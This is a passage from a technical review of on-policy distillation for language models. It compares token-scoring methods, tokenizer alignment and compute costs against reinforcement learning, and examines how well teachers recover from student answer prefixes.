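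*Compatibility Matters* points out that the student's probability outside the chosen set receives no direct signal. This can hide large errors. If the set consists of the teacher's most likely tokens, a student could put 90% of its probability on a token outside the set and still have a loss of zero, as long as it divided the remaining 10% among the set's tokens in the teacher's proportions.

Fu and colleagues compared sampled-token scoring with top-32 scoring, which uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 28.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before distillation. Sampled-token scoring raised the average to 36.4%, and top-32 scoring raised it to 41.7%. When training alternated between mathematics and simulated household tasks, the mathematics average was 34.8% with sampled-token scoring and 41.7% with top-32 scoring. The 19.8% gain in the paper's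 abstract is the relative increase from 34.8% to 41.7%.

A few problems can noticeably change these averages. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and in the mathematics-only comparison, a net gain of seven AIME problems accounts for almost nine tenths of the difference. A less noisy test averages 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. On that test, sampled-token scoring reached 20.4% and top-32 scoring reached 17.7%. When the student used top-p sampling, which here restricts it to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of its probability, top-32 scoring did better, at 23.6% against 21.6%.

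A way to reduce noise that takes less computation is to keep the single token but subtract a reference value, or baseline, from its score. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the student's average score at the prefix, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The baseline doesn't depend on which token the student wrote, so it leaves the average update unchanged. It helps most where the teacher gives a low probability to everything the student is likely to write, because the scores there are all large and negative and the useful information is in their differences.

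Oh and colleagues trained three students on mathematics and averaged their accuracy over several benchmarks:

| Scoring | Noise from the draw | Biased? | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo-3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | | | 20.6% | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| Sampled token | High | No | 29.8% | 42.9% | 29.9% |
| Student's top 20 | None | Yes | 30.2% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Full vocabulary | None | No | 33.0% | 45.1% | 31.8% |
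| Sampled token, top-20 baseline | Low | No | 33.0% | 45.3% | 33.1% |

The baseline matched full-vocabulary scoring in mathematics but did slightly worse in science and instruction following. Different versions of the baseline reduced gradient variance by 45–74%, and at 4 billion parameters a training step took up to 57.7% less time than with full-vocabulary scoring. A rough baseline computed from the student's top 5 tokens worked about as well, because an error in the baseline affects only the noise in the gradient.

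A baseline doesn't reduce noise at every prefix, though. In the three-token example, subtracting the average score makes all three updates lower A but roughly doubles their variance, because the rarer draw of B now causes a much larger update. The average score only approximates the best baseline, as Oh and colleagues note.

Oh and colleagues suggest that top-20 scoring gained so little because it is biased, although they also found that its estimate of reverse KL is close to the full value. Even a small total probability outside the top-20 set may matter. Rescaling doesn't push the student to reduce it, and a student that leaves 0.1% there will write about two such tokens in a 2,000-token answer. This would also explain why top-32 scoring needed top-p sampling in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

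Song and Zheng describe estimators that remove the bias by comparing a small set of tokens exactly and adding a correction whenever the student writes a token outside that set. Fu and colleagues tried two such corrections, and neither raised the students' average score. In mathematics-only training, the students with corrections averaged 41.2% and 38.1%, compared with 41.7% for the plain top-32 version. In alternating training, they averaged 36.2% and 33.7%, while the plain version again averaged 41.7%.

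### Good tokens that the student almost never writes

A negative score makes the written token less likely, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the update raises each other token's logit in proportion to the student's current probability for it, and does not use the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. In the three-token example, writing A raised B's logit three times as much as C's because the student already gave B three times C's probability.

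*STEPS* (2026) gives an example in which the student almost never writes a token that is a reasonable choice for the teacher. The student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.699 and 0.300, and the teacher gives them 0.200, 0.020 and 0.780. The average reverse-KL update raises the first token's logit by only 0.007 times the step size. A forward-KL update raises it by 0.199 times the step size, which is about 27 times as much.

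If the student wrote the first token, its score would be +5.3 and the update would strongly reinforce it, but this happens only about once in a thousand visits to the prefix. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes this asymmetry, in which sampling often exposes the tokens a student overuses but rarely the ones it underuses.

Comparing the full vocabulary doesn't solve the problem if the divergence is still reverse KL, because 0.007 is already the average over all possible draws. *ReTaCo* (2026) shows more generally that as the student's probability for a token goes to zero, the reverse-KL gradient for its logit also goes to zero, while the size of the forward-KL gradient approaches the teacher's probability.

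The score can be zero even when the two models disagree about other tokens. If both models give the written token a probability of 0.4, the update changes nothing, even if the teacher puts the other 0.6 on a token the student never writes. Jia and colleagues found that most sampled tokens have scores close to zero.

Their remedy keeps the usual update for tokens with positive scores. At every other position it applies forward KL over the teacher's likeliest tokens. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, after either a short or a long period of supervised training, and averaged accuracy over three sets of competition problems:

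| Method | After short warm-up | After long warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| Sampled-token scoring | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Forward KL at every position | 40.9% | 49.7% |
| Forward KL only where the score is zero or negative | 43.1% | 53.4% |

After the short warm-up, standard on-policy distillation made the student worse, as one would expect if the student still gave many of the tokens it needed a very low probability. Jia and colleagues also tested applying forward KL only where the teacher's probability for the written token was at least 0.2 below the student's. This version still clearly beat the standard method, although it applied forward KL to fewer than 10% of tokens.

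The problem is most serious when the student lacks knowledge that the teacher has. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with two student models and two datasets. In all four combinations, on-policy distillation with reverse KL did worse than every method that trained on a fixed set of teacher text. The earlier supervised training in the Thinking Machines recipe matters because on-policy distillation works with the tokens that the student can already write.

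### When the two models split text differently

Even closely related models don't always split text into the same tokens. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's starting model, but the two could still split special markers differently. For example, the marker that opens a model's reasoning is a word in angle brackets. The student might write the opening bracket as its own token, where the teacher would use a token that joins the bracket to the word's first two letters. The teacher then gives the student's bracket a very low score, even though the text is the same.

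Leaving such markers out of the scoring raised the mathematics-only average for sampled-token scoring from 36.4% to 40.7%. It made little difference to top-32 scoring, which averaged 41.7% without this change and 41.5% with it.

The mismatch affects ordinary words too when the models come from different families. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score short chunks of text instead of single tokens. Suppose the student writes "unbelievable" as "un" and "believable", while the teacher's vocabulary splits it into "unbel" and "ievable". Starting from the left, the program adds tokens to whichever version is shorter until both cover the same characters. Here they first match at the end of the word, so the whole word becomes one chunk.

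The program then adds up each model's log-probabilities within the chunk. The chunk's score is the teacher's total minus the student's, and the program divides it among the student's tokens in proportion to their log-probabilities. Suppose the student splits a word into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.1 for the word, while the teacher gives the word a probability of 0.05. The word's score is −0.69, of which the first token receives −0.21 and the second, less likely token receives −0.48. When a chunk contains one token from each model, the method gives the ordinary per-token score.

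Niu and colleagues used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 student with a Qwen3 teacher. The student's average score on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 40.7%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average rose from 48.8% to 52.0%. Two earlier methods for mismatched vocabularies added less than one point in each case. However, they didn't train on the student's own text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the new alignment.

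Song and Zheng point out that matching the characters also doesn't make the probabilities fully comparable. A vocabulary often allows several ways to split the same word, and the teacher's total covers only one, so it can understate how likely the teacher was to write that word. Top-k and full-vocabulary scoring have a further difficulty because they also compare tokens the student didn't write, which have no shared text to align.

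## What a score on every token adds to a single verdict on the answer

Scoring every token takes a second model and extra computation. The premise is that this is worthwhile because many scores teach the student more than a single reward for the whole answer does.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information you get from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An outcome reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones carries at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is, and less when the verdict is easy to predict. If the student solves a problem one time in ten, each verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. This falls to 0.08 bits if the student solves it one time in a hundred, and to zero if it never does.

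Because every token gets a score, the amount a model can learn from an answer grows with the answer's length. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning provides a constant number of bits of information per answer, while distillation provides a number proportional to the token count.

But the information grows in proportion to the answer's length only in the best case, when longer answers also contain proportionally more places where the student has something to learn. If a 1,000-token answer contains one bad token, which could be anywhere, and the scores only show which one it is, they provide about 10 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. If a 10,000-token answer contains one bad token, they provide about 13 bits.

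Those bits are also about what the teacher would have written, whereas the outcome reward's single bit is about whether the answer is right.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from Alibaba. The Qwen team started from a student with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on teacher text. They then continued its training on mathematics and coding questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation:

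| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation raised scores more than reinforcement learning did on every benchmark, in about a tenth of the GPU time. The Qwen team also measured the share of problems each model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. On both AIME competitions, this share stayed the same after reinforcement learning and rose by 3.3 percentage points after distillation. The team takes the rise as a sign that the student can explore more widely, but each competition has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem.

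The two runs differ in more than how detailed the feedback is. Reinforcement learning can only build on good answers that the student already produces sometimes. A stronger teacher has skills from its own training that the student can learn, so distillation might have done better even with less detailed feedback.

Thinking Machines ran an experiment that removes part of this difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. They estimate that distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer updates and, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, 50 to 100 times less computation.

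The teacher's only advantage here was that it had already found a better way of solving the problems. It was no larger than the student and had no better general training. Thinking Machines argue that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on this search, trying small variations until one works, while a model trained by distillation only has to copy the final strategy. The experiment therefore measures how much faster a model can copy a strategy than discover it, which still took the teacher all 70 updates.

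*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found a smaller gap with a smaller student. A variant of distillation raised a student with 1.7 billion parameters from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates. Reinforcement learning brought the student to about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. That teacher, too, had already gone through 105 updates of reinforcement learning on the task.

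A test of the effect of denser feedback alone would keep the same teacher and the same student text, but replace the separate scores with their sum. Fu, Huang and colleagues came close to this in a small experiment with a point moving along a line, and separate scores worked better there too.

### The savings over copying

Thinking Machines also compared on-policy distillation with further copying of teacher text. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 worked answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates, using about 77,000 prompts with four answers each. They estimated that copying would need about 2 million examples to reach the same score. Their published operation counts, in units of 10²⁰, are:

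| Training | Teacher | Student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the first 400,000 examples | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Copying up to 2 million examples (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On-policy distillation uses 0.84 + 0.82 = 1.66 units of compute. If someone has already published suitable teacher answers, copying them uses only the student's 15 units, which is about 9 times as much (15 / 1.66) and matches the reported saving. If the teacher still has to write the answers, copying uses 34 + 15 = 49 units, or about 30 times as much (49 / 1.66).

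Thinking Machines got the figure of 2 million examples by extrapolation, without training the student on that many. They assumed that each doubling of the data would keep adding about the same number of points, which works out at 4.3. If each doubling added 5 points, the ninefold saving would fall to about sevenfold, and if it added 3, the saving would rise to about twentyfold. They call the extrapolation optimistic for copying, since the score might level off before it reaches 70%.

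These savings are weak evidence for premise 2, because copying also provides a training signal on every token. They better support premise 1, that the student should train on its own text. Thinking Machines do estimate that reinforcement learning takes about as much compute as copying 2 million examples, but they had to convert the Qwen team's GPU-hours using assumptions about the training software.

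### What the cost figures leave out

Both routes begin with the 400,000 copied examples, which required 12.3 units, over seven times as much as the distillation that followed. The counts for 2 million examples are four times those for 400,000, so they seem to cover only the additional 1.6 million. Including the first stage in both totals reduces the saving from about 30 times to about 4 times.

The Qwen team's 1,800 GPU-hours cover only the student's distillation. The largest omission is the compute used to train the teacher. The team's flagship models, which serve as teachers for the smaller ones, went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning.

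Suppose that training the teacher took 17,920 GPU-hours, as many as reinforcement learning took for the student. Producing one student by distillation would then take 19,720 GPU-hours in total, more than training it directly. Producing two students would take 21,520 GPU-hours by distillation, compared with 35,840 by direct training. If the teacher took ten times as many GPU-hours to train, distillation would use fewer GPU-hours overall only with twelve or more students.

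Song and Zheng note that a developer can spread the cost of a teacher over several uses. A company that sells its largest model has to train that model anyway, and anyone can download an open one. For these developers, a roughly tenfold saving is realistic. But a skill that no available model has yet still requires the expense of reinforcement learning.

### Training on a single problem

A long answer gets many scores, but they may repeat the same information. One way to check is to train on far fewer problems. Thinking Machines repeated their experiment with the base model using a single calculus problem, a limit involving cube roots. The student wrote 256 answers to it in each of 20 updates, and training on those 5,120 answers was enough for it to roughly match the teacher on AIME 2024.

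*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this more closely, mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that started at an average of 59.1% on three mathematics benchmarks. After 300 updates, the student reached 68.5% when trained on one problem and 69.8% when trained on the full set of about 17,000, so one problem gave 87% of the gain. By 1,000 updates that share had dropped to 72%, because the student trained on the full set kept improving. These runs compared the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. When only the sampled token was scored, one problem gave about two thirds of the gain at 300 updates.

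Distillation on a single problem worked about as well when the student never solved the problem as when it always did. An outcome reward provides no training signal on a problem the student never solves, because every answer gets the same verdict. The distillation result is therefore the clearest support for premise 2.

They also trained two students on the same single problem of medium difficulty, one with distillation and one with reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 updates, distillation improved benchmark accuracy more than twice as much as reinforcement learning, and it was still ahead when both had generated the same number of tokens. Reinforcement learning stopped getting a useful signal once nearly every answer was correct. But the outcome reward carries information only about that one problem, while the teacher's probabilities also reflect what the teacher learned from other problems.

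To explain why so little data is enough, Fu, He and colleagues sorted student prefixes into 200 groups by the teacher's internal representation of them. Answers to one problem reached 71.5% of the groups that full training reached. Answers to sixteen dissimilar problems reached 98.9%, and training on those problems matched the accuracy of full training. Students did almost as well when they trained on general chat requests instead of problems, or on an empty request followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning.

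So most of the 17,000 problems repeat what the student can learn from a handful. Using more problems didn't speed up learning either. With 1, 4, 16 or all 17,000 problems, the student removed 78–84% of its disagreement with the teacher between updates 30 and 300, and each update removed a smaller share of the remaining disagreement than the one before.

A second study, *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), trained on each of 24 problems separately. Training on the best one gave an average accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 53.7% for the full set, and the result stayed stable for 2,000 updates. Hard problems consistently worked better than easy ones. Fu, He and colleagues did not find this difference, but they compared only three problems.

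A way of reasoning, which shows up in almost any answer, carries over more easily than facts do. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used synthetic tasks to separate the two. When the teacher had an extra skill, the share of exactly correct student answers rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models tested. When the teacher instead had factual knowledge that the student lacked, the share never passed about 30%. The remaining disagreement between teacher and student was mostly at the digits that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher's predictions were confident and the student's were guesses.

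### Training on one token in a hundred

Another way to test for repetition is to keep all the answers and discard most of the scores. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) ranks tokens by how reliable their updates are under sampled-token scoring. It measures reliability as the squared size of the average update divided by the average squared error of a single draw, assuming the best possible baseline. This ratio is about 2.4 in the three-token example from the previous section. In real answers, fewer than 0.1% of tokens had an estimated ratio above 1. So for nearly all tokens, the noise in a single score is larger than the signal. Training on all of them works because the noise partly averages out.

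The experiments used two pairs of models. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, the students scored as follows:

| Tokens used for training | 1.5B student, 1.5B teacher | 1.7B student, 4B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before distillation) | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| All | 47.0% | 12.3% |
| Random 1% | 43.0% | 11.4% |
| Most reliable 1% | 45.6% | 12.7% |
| Random 0.1% | 42.9% | 11.3% |
| Most reliable 0.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% |

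In the first pair, training on the most reliable 0.1% of tokens gave about 70% of the gain from training on all of them. In the second, it gave a larger gain than training on all of them, although all the gains there were small. On a medical benchmark, a student trained on 0.1% of tokens scored 45.3, compared with 45.8 for training on all of them and 38.2 before distillation. In that experiment, 0.1% was roughly one token per answer, so the student learned from about as many scores as an outcome reward would have given it.

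The advantage of token scores must then come largely from where in the answer they apply. The medical student model barely improved when it trained on 0.1% of tokens taken from the start of its answers.

The other scores may still have been necessary. To find the most reliable tokens, the program compares both models' most likely tokens at every position, so the teacher has to process the whole answer. Some gains may also come from something other than the teacher's information, since *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports substantial gains from a version of the training without a teacher.

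### How released models use the method

The small Qwen3 models use the original setup of a large teacher and a small student. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the later Qwen models that also process images do the same, first copying the teacher's answers and then training on their own answers.

Developers of several large models use the method instead to combine skills. Reinforcement learning on one skill often weakens another. A developer can avoid this by training a separate specialist for each skill and then distilling all the specialists into one student. The student answers questions from every field, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each answer. The slow search of reinforcement learning happens once per specialist, and distillation then copies the results into the student.

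The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Xiaomi's model, which has 309 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety, mostly with reinforcement learning. In the final stage, each token's advantage is its score from the relevant teacher plus a weighted outcome reward:

advantage = ln q(v) − ln p(v) + α × outcome advantage

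The results for five of the twelve reported benchmarks show how uneven the merging was:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

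The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve, but Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains goes too far. On web research, the student closed only a third of the gap. In creative writing, where the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student got worse. The cases where it beat its teachers don't show what token scores can do alone, because Xiaomi adds the outcome reward by default.

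*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar final stage for a model trained with several successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round eroded some earlier skills, so the developers restored those skills by using checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. Their reinforcement learning needed a large group of answers to each prompt to judge whether an answer was better than average, but they note that the final stage did not.

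Thinking Machines tested the same idea on a small scale. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then brought instruction following back to 83%. The score on company questions also rose, to 41%, even though the original model had never seen the documents.

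DeepSeek-V4 applies the method at the largest scale of these examples. Its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), its training used more than ten teachers and scoring over the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Fu, He and colleagues also list Kimi K3 among the models trained with on-policy distillation.

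Newer releases vary the method. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5, which also handles images, includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit unwanted changes. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model for engineering tasks, describes merging four specialists with forward KL over each teacher's 32 most likely tokens. The loss groups all other tokens into one extra category instead of ignoring them, so it penalizes a student for putting too much probability outside the set, which ordinary top-k scoring can miss. If the teacher puts 95% of its probability inside the set and the student puts 90% outside it, the loss is at least about 2.

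Companies rarely report separately how much performance is lost when one student learns from several specialist teachers. Fu, He and colleagues measured this loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter student with one teacher each for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Three students, each distilled separately and tested in its own field, averaged 53.8%. A single student trained by all three teachers averaged 52.8%, up from 43.5% before training. Sixteen problems per field were again enough, giving 52.9%. Song and Zheng caution that good specialists don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. The test also used only three teachers, so the loss could be larger with ten.

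## How often the teacher can still solve the problem from the student's unfinished work

Premise 3 is that a stronger teacher's predictions remain reliable at the prefixes the student reaches. To test this, researchers cut off a student's answer partway, have the teacher finish it, and check whether the final answer is correct. The test is also relevant to DAgger's assumption that the expert can repair the learner's mistakes.

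### The test

Zhang and colleagues call the result recovery accuracy. For a student answer of L tokens and a fraction r, they keep the first k = r × L tokens, rounded down, and let the teacher continue from there:

recovery accuracy at r = average of V(question, first k student tokens, teacher's continuation)

V is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers the questions, the student's answers and the teacher's continuations. When r is 0, the teacher receives only the question, so recovery accuracy is the teacher's ordinary accuracy.

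In the arithmetic example, cutting the student's answer in half might leave "4 + 3 = 7, and". The teacher can't delete any of this. It recovers if it then corrects the order of operations and reaches 19, and fails if it writes "7 × 5 = 35". Despite the name, the measure also counts prefixes that contain no error.

Zhang and colleagues used five sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, and HMMT 2024 and 2025. The student wrote one answer to each problem, and the teacher continued that answer 16 times from each point where it was cut off. Averaging over the 16 continuations removes much of the randomness in the teacher's sampling, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in the student's, and a competition with 30 problems has only 30 student answers.

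### How far accuracy falls

In one teacher-student pair, Qwen3-4B continued answers started by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size without Qwen3-4B's post-training. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued answers started by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Share of the student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
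| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student's own accuracy | 12.49% | 29.58% |

When the teacher Qwen3-4B continues from the first half of a student's answer, it loses more than half its accuracy, and nearly all of that loss comes from the first quarter of the answer. The DeepSeek teacher loses about a fifth of its accuracy at the halfway point. The loss is proportionally larger on harder problems. When Qwen3-4B continues from the first nine-tenths of a student's answer, its accuracy falls from 88.9% to 53.2% on AMC 2023 and from 44.4% to 6.5% on HMMT 2025.

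Part of this fall is built into the test. If the teacher receives the student's entire answer, it has nothing left to write, so recovery accuracy equals the student's own accuracy. Every curve must therefore fall from the teacher's accuracy to the student's. If the fall were a straight line, the DeepSeek teacher would score 38.1% halfway through the student's answer, close to its actual 37.1%. Qwen3-4B would score 48.9% after a quarter of the answer, but it scored 32.8%, and this early drop still needs explaining.

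Zhang and colleagues also compare the teacher with the student at the same prefixes, reasoning that a teacher is informative only where it does better than the student. They argue that a student continuing its own text is just writing another answer, so its accuracy stays at 12.49% or 29.58% wherever the cut falls. Qwen3-4B's lead over the student shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9 at the last cut, and the DeepSeek teacher's lead shrinks from 17.1 to 6.9.

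That argument is exact only if every cut falls at the same token position, but here the position depends on the answer's length. Suppose a student gives a correct 10-token answer half the time and a wrong 1,000-token answer the other half, and both start the same way. If every answer is cut in half, the student will finish correctly half the time from the 5-token beginnings and never from the 500-token ones. Its accuracy at the halfway cut is then 25%, although its ordinary accuracy is 50%. If wrong answers tend to be longer, these figures underestimate the teacher's remaining lead.

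*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller fall. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, averaged 57.80% alone on eight mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.66% when it continued a 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers that had been cut off at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% points. The student solved only 22.5% of these problems itself, so most of the prefixes presumably came from wrong answers.

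### A change in how the teacher writes

One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher loses 28 points after a quarter of an answer, while another loses 4 on average. A likely reason is that the first teacher has a thinking mode, in which it writes long exploratory reasoning before its answer. When it answers directly instead, it is much weaker at competition problems.

Scores from two other papers can be used to check this. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on. *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen3-4B, but the model's answers averaged only about 4,100 tokens across seven benchmarks, which suggests that thinking mode was off.

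| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, thinking mode (Wang and colleagues) | 74.9% | 66.4% | 42.2% |
| Alone (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.1% | 64.2% | 44.4% |
| After a quarter of a student answer (Zhang and colleagues) | 38.3% | 27.1% | 16.7% |
| Alone, short answers (Zu and colleagues) | 23.3% | 31.7% | 15.0% |

When the teacher solved problems from the start, it scored about the same as Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. When it continued from the first quarter of a student's answer, its score was much closer to that of the version that writes short answers. The student was a base model with no training in thinking mode, so the teacher was probably continuing a direct answer. In that case, the teacher could lose most of its advantage even if the student had not yet made a mistake.

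The other pairs fit this explanation. Both DeepSeek models write long reasoning, so the teacher in that pair continues the kind of text it writes itself. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has no thinking mode, so it cannot lose one.

The lower figure is still the relevant one for distillation, because the teacher scores the student's text without reasoning first. But that also makes 61% the wrong baseline for measuring how much harm the student's text does.

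### Right and wrong student answers

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a control by separating the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The teacher was again Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already received 80 updates of on-policy distillation. The experiment took 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers, cut each one at the paragraph breaks nearest to every eighth of its length, and had both models write 16 continuations from each cut. It also divided the incorrect answers by whether the teacher could solve the problem at least half the time without a prefix.

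| Student's answer | Teacher, no prefix | Teacher, last cut | Student, no prefix | Student, last cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 93% or more | 93% or more | 81% | 94% |
| Incorrect, teacher usually solves the problem | 82% | 29% | 34% | 10% |
| Incorrect, teacher usually fails | 14% | 5% | | |

A long student prefix evidently lowers the teacher's accuracy only when the student is heading toward a wrong answer. The drop is severe even on problems the teacher can normally solve.

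When the teacher continues the student's unfinished work, it often reaches the same wrong answer as the student. On the problems it could usually solve, 1% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer when it started from the question alone. When it started from the student's work up to the last cut, 35% did, which was half of all its failures. Errors unrelated to the student's would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number so often.

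Wang and colleagues found the same split with a teacher that was given the solution. In their method, self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets a reference solution and is told to understand each step without copying it, then derive the same final answer through its own reasoning. The prompt also encourages the teacher to try different approaches and to backtrack if something doesn't work.

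The experiment used Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and four mathematics datasets. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the prefix of an incorrect student answer grew longer, but it stayed level or rose with longer prefixes of correct answers. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain the fall, because the prompt contained the full solution.

The teacher's uncertainty followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues tracked its average entropy from the start of each answer. Entropy was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers at first, but after about 100 tokens it stayed higher for the incorrect ones. So the teacher's predictions started to differ early, although higher entropy alone doesn't show that they were worse.

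*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses the term "prefix failure" for cases where the student's unfinished solution (the prefix) contains errors and can't lead to the correct answer unless the teacher retracts or contradicts part of it. The teacher then splits its probability between continuations that build on the error and continuations that correct it, and how often it still reaches the correct answer depends heavily on that split.

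The teacher may be able to identify an error and still build on it when continuing the student's work. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* also tested this by asking the teacher to list the errors in each prefix without showing it the reference answer. A larger model that did see the reference answer then judged the list and accepted 73–81% of the flagged errors. This share was about the same for prefixes from which the teacher rarely recovered and those from which it nearly always did.

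This evidence is weaker than it looks because the judge also accepted errors that merely followed from earlier ones. Many paragraphs late in a wrong solution contain such errors, so even a careless critic would often be right. The figure also leaves out errors the teacher missed. Still, asking the teacher for a critique clearly draws out information that doesn't reliably appear when it continues the text, and standard distillation uses only the teacher's probabilities for continuing.

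### How much of the training this affects

In the same experiment, an estimated third of all training tokens followed a prefix from which the teacher rarely recovered. Incorrect answers made up 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of the tokens in those answers came after a cut from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time (0.61 × 0.53 ≈ 0.32).

But the teacher can still help where its chance of success is low. From the last cut in the wrong answers to problems the teacher could usually solve, the teacher succeeded 29% of the time and the student 10%. A student that learned to continue exactly like the teacher would nearly triple its success rate from those prefixes. The student figures come from actual continuations, so they avoid the problem with the flat baseline that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

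The results therefore support a weaker version of premise 3. The teacher still does better than the student when continuing the student's failed work, but it is far less reliable than its benchmark score implies. For the third of tokens with the worst prefixes, the teacher usually gets the problem wrong too. Some of these tokens come from problems the teacher can't solve even from scratch, so the student's text isn't the cause of those failures.

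The results are hard to reconcile with the four-point fall that Ma and colleagues found for the same teacher. Across both groups of incorrect answers, the teacher's accuracy fell from about 53% to 19%. Ma and colleagues averaged over correct and incorrect answers, but their student solved only 22.5% of the problems, so the correct answers can't have hidden much of a drop. However, their student was the original 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the other experiment used one that had already trained on this teacher's scores. That training may make the student's mistakes look more like the teacher's own reasoning, and so make the teacher more likely to continue them, but neither study tested this.

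### Whether the prefix leaves room to recover

A teacher could also fail because the student's prefix leaves it too little room to solve the problem. A cut at 90% might come just before the student states its result, and a long prefix uses up part of the limit on total length. In these cases, low recovery accuracy would reflect where the cut was made more than how good the teacher's predictions are.

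Two groups used reinforcement learning to train teachers to continue student prefixes, with a reward for a correct final answer, and then tested the same teachers again. Their results count against this explanation. The last column shows accuracy at the 90% cut for the Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek teachers, and average accuracy over the four cuts that Ma and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| Teacher | Extra training | Alone | Continuing student answers |
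| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | On student prefixes | 54.4% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 46.6% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | On student prefixes | 49.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | None | 57.8% | 53.7% |
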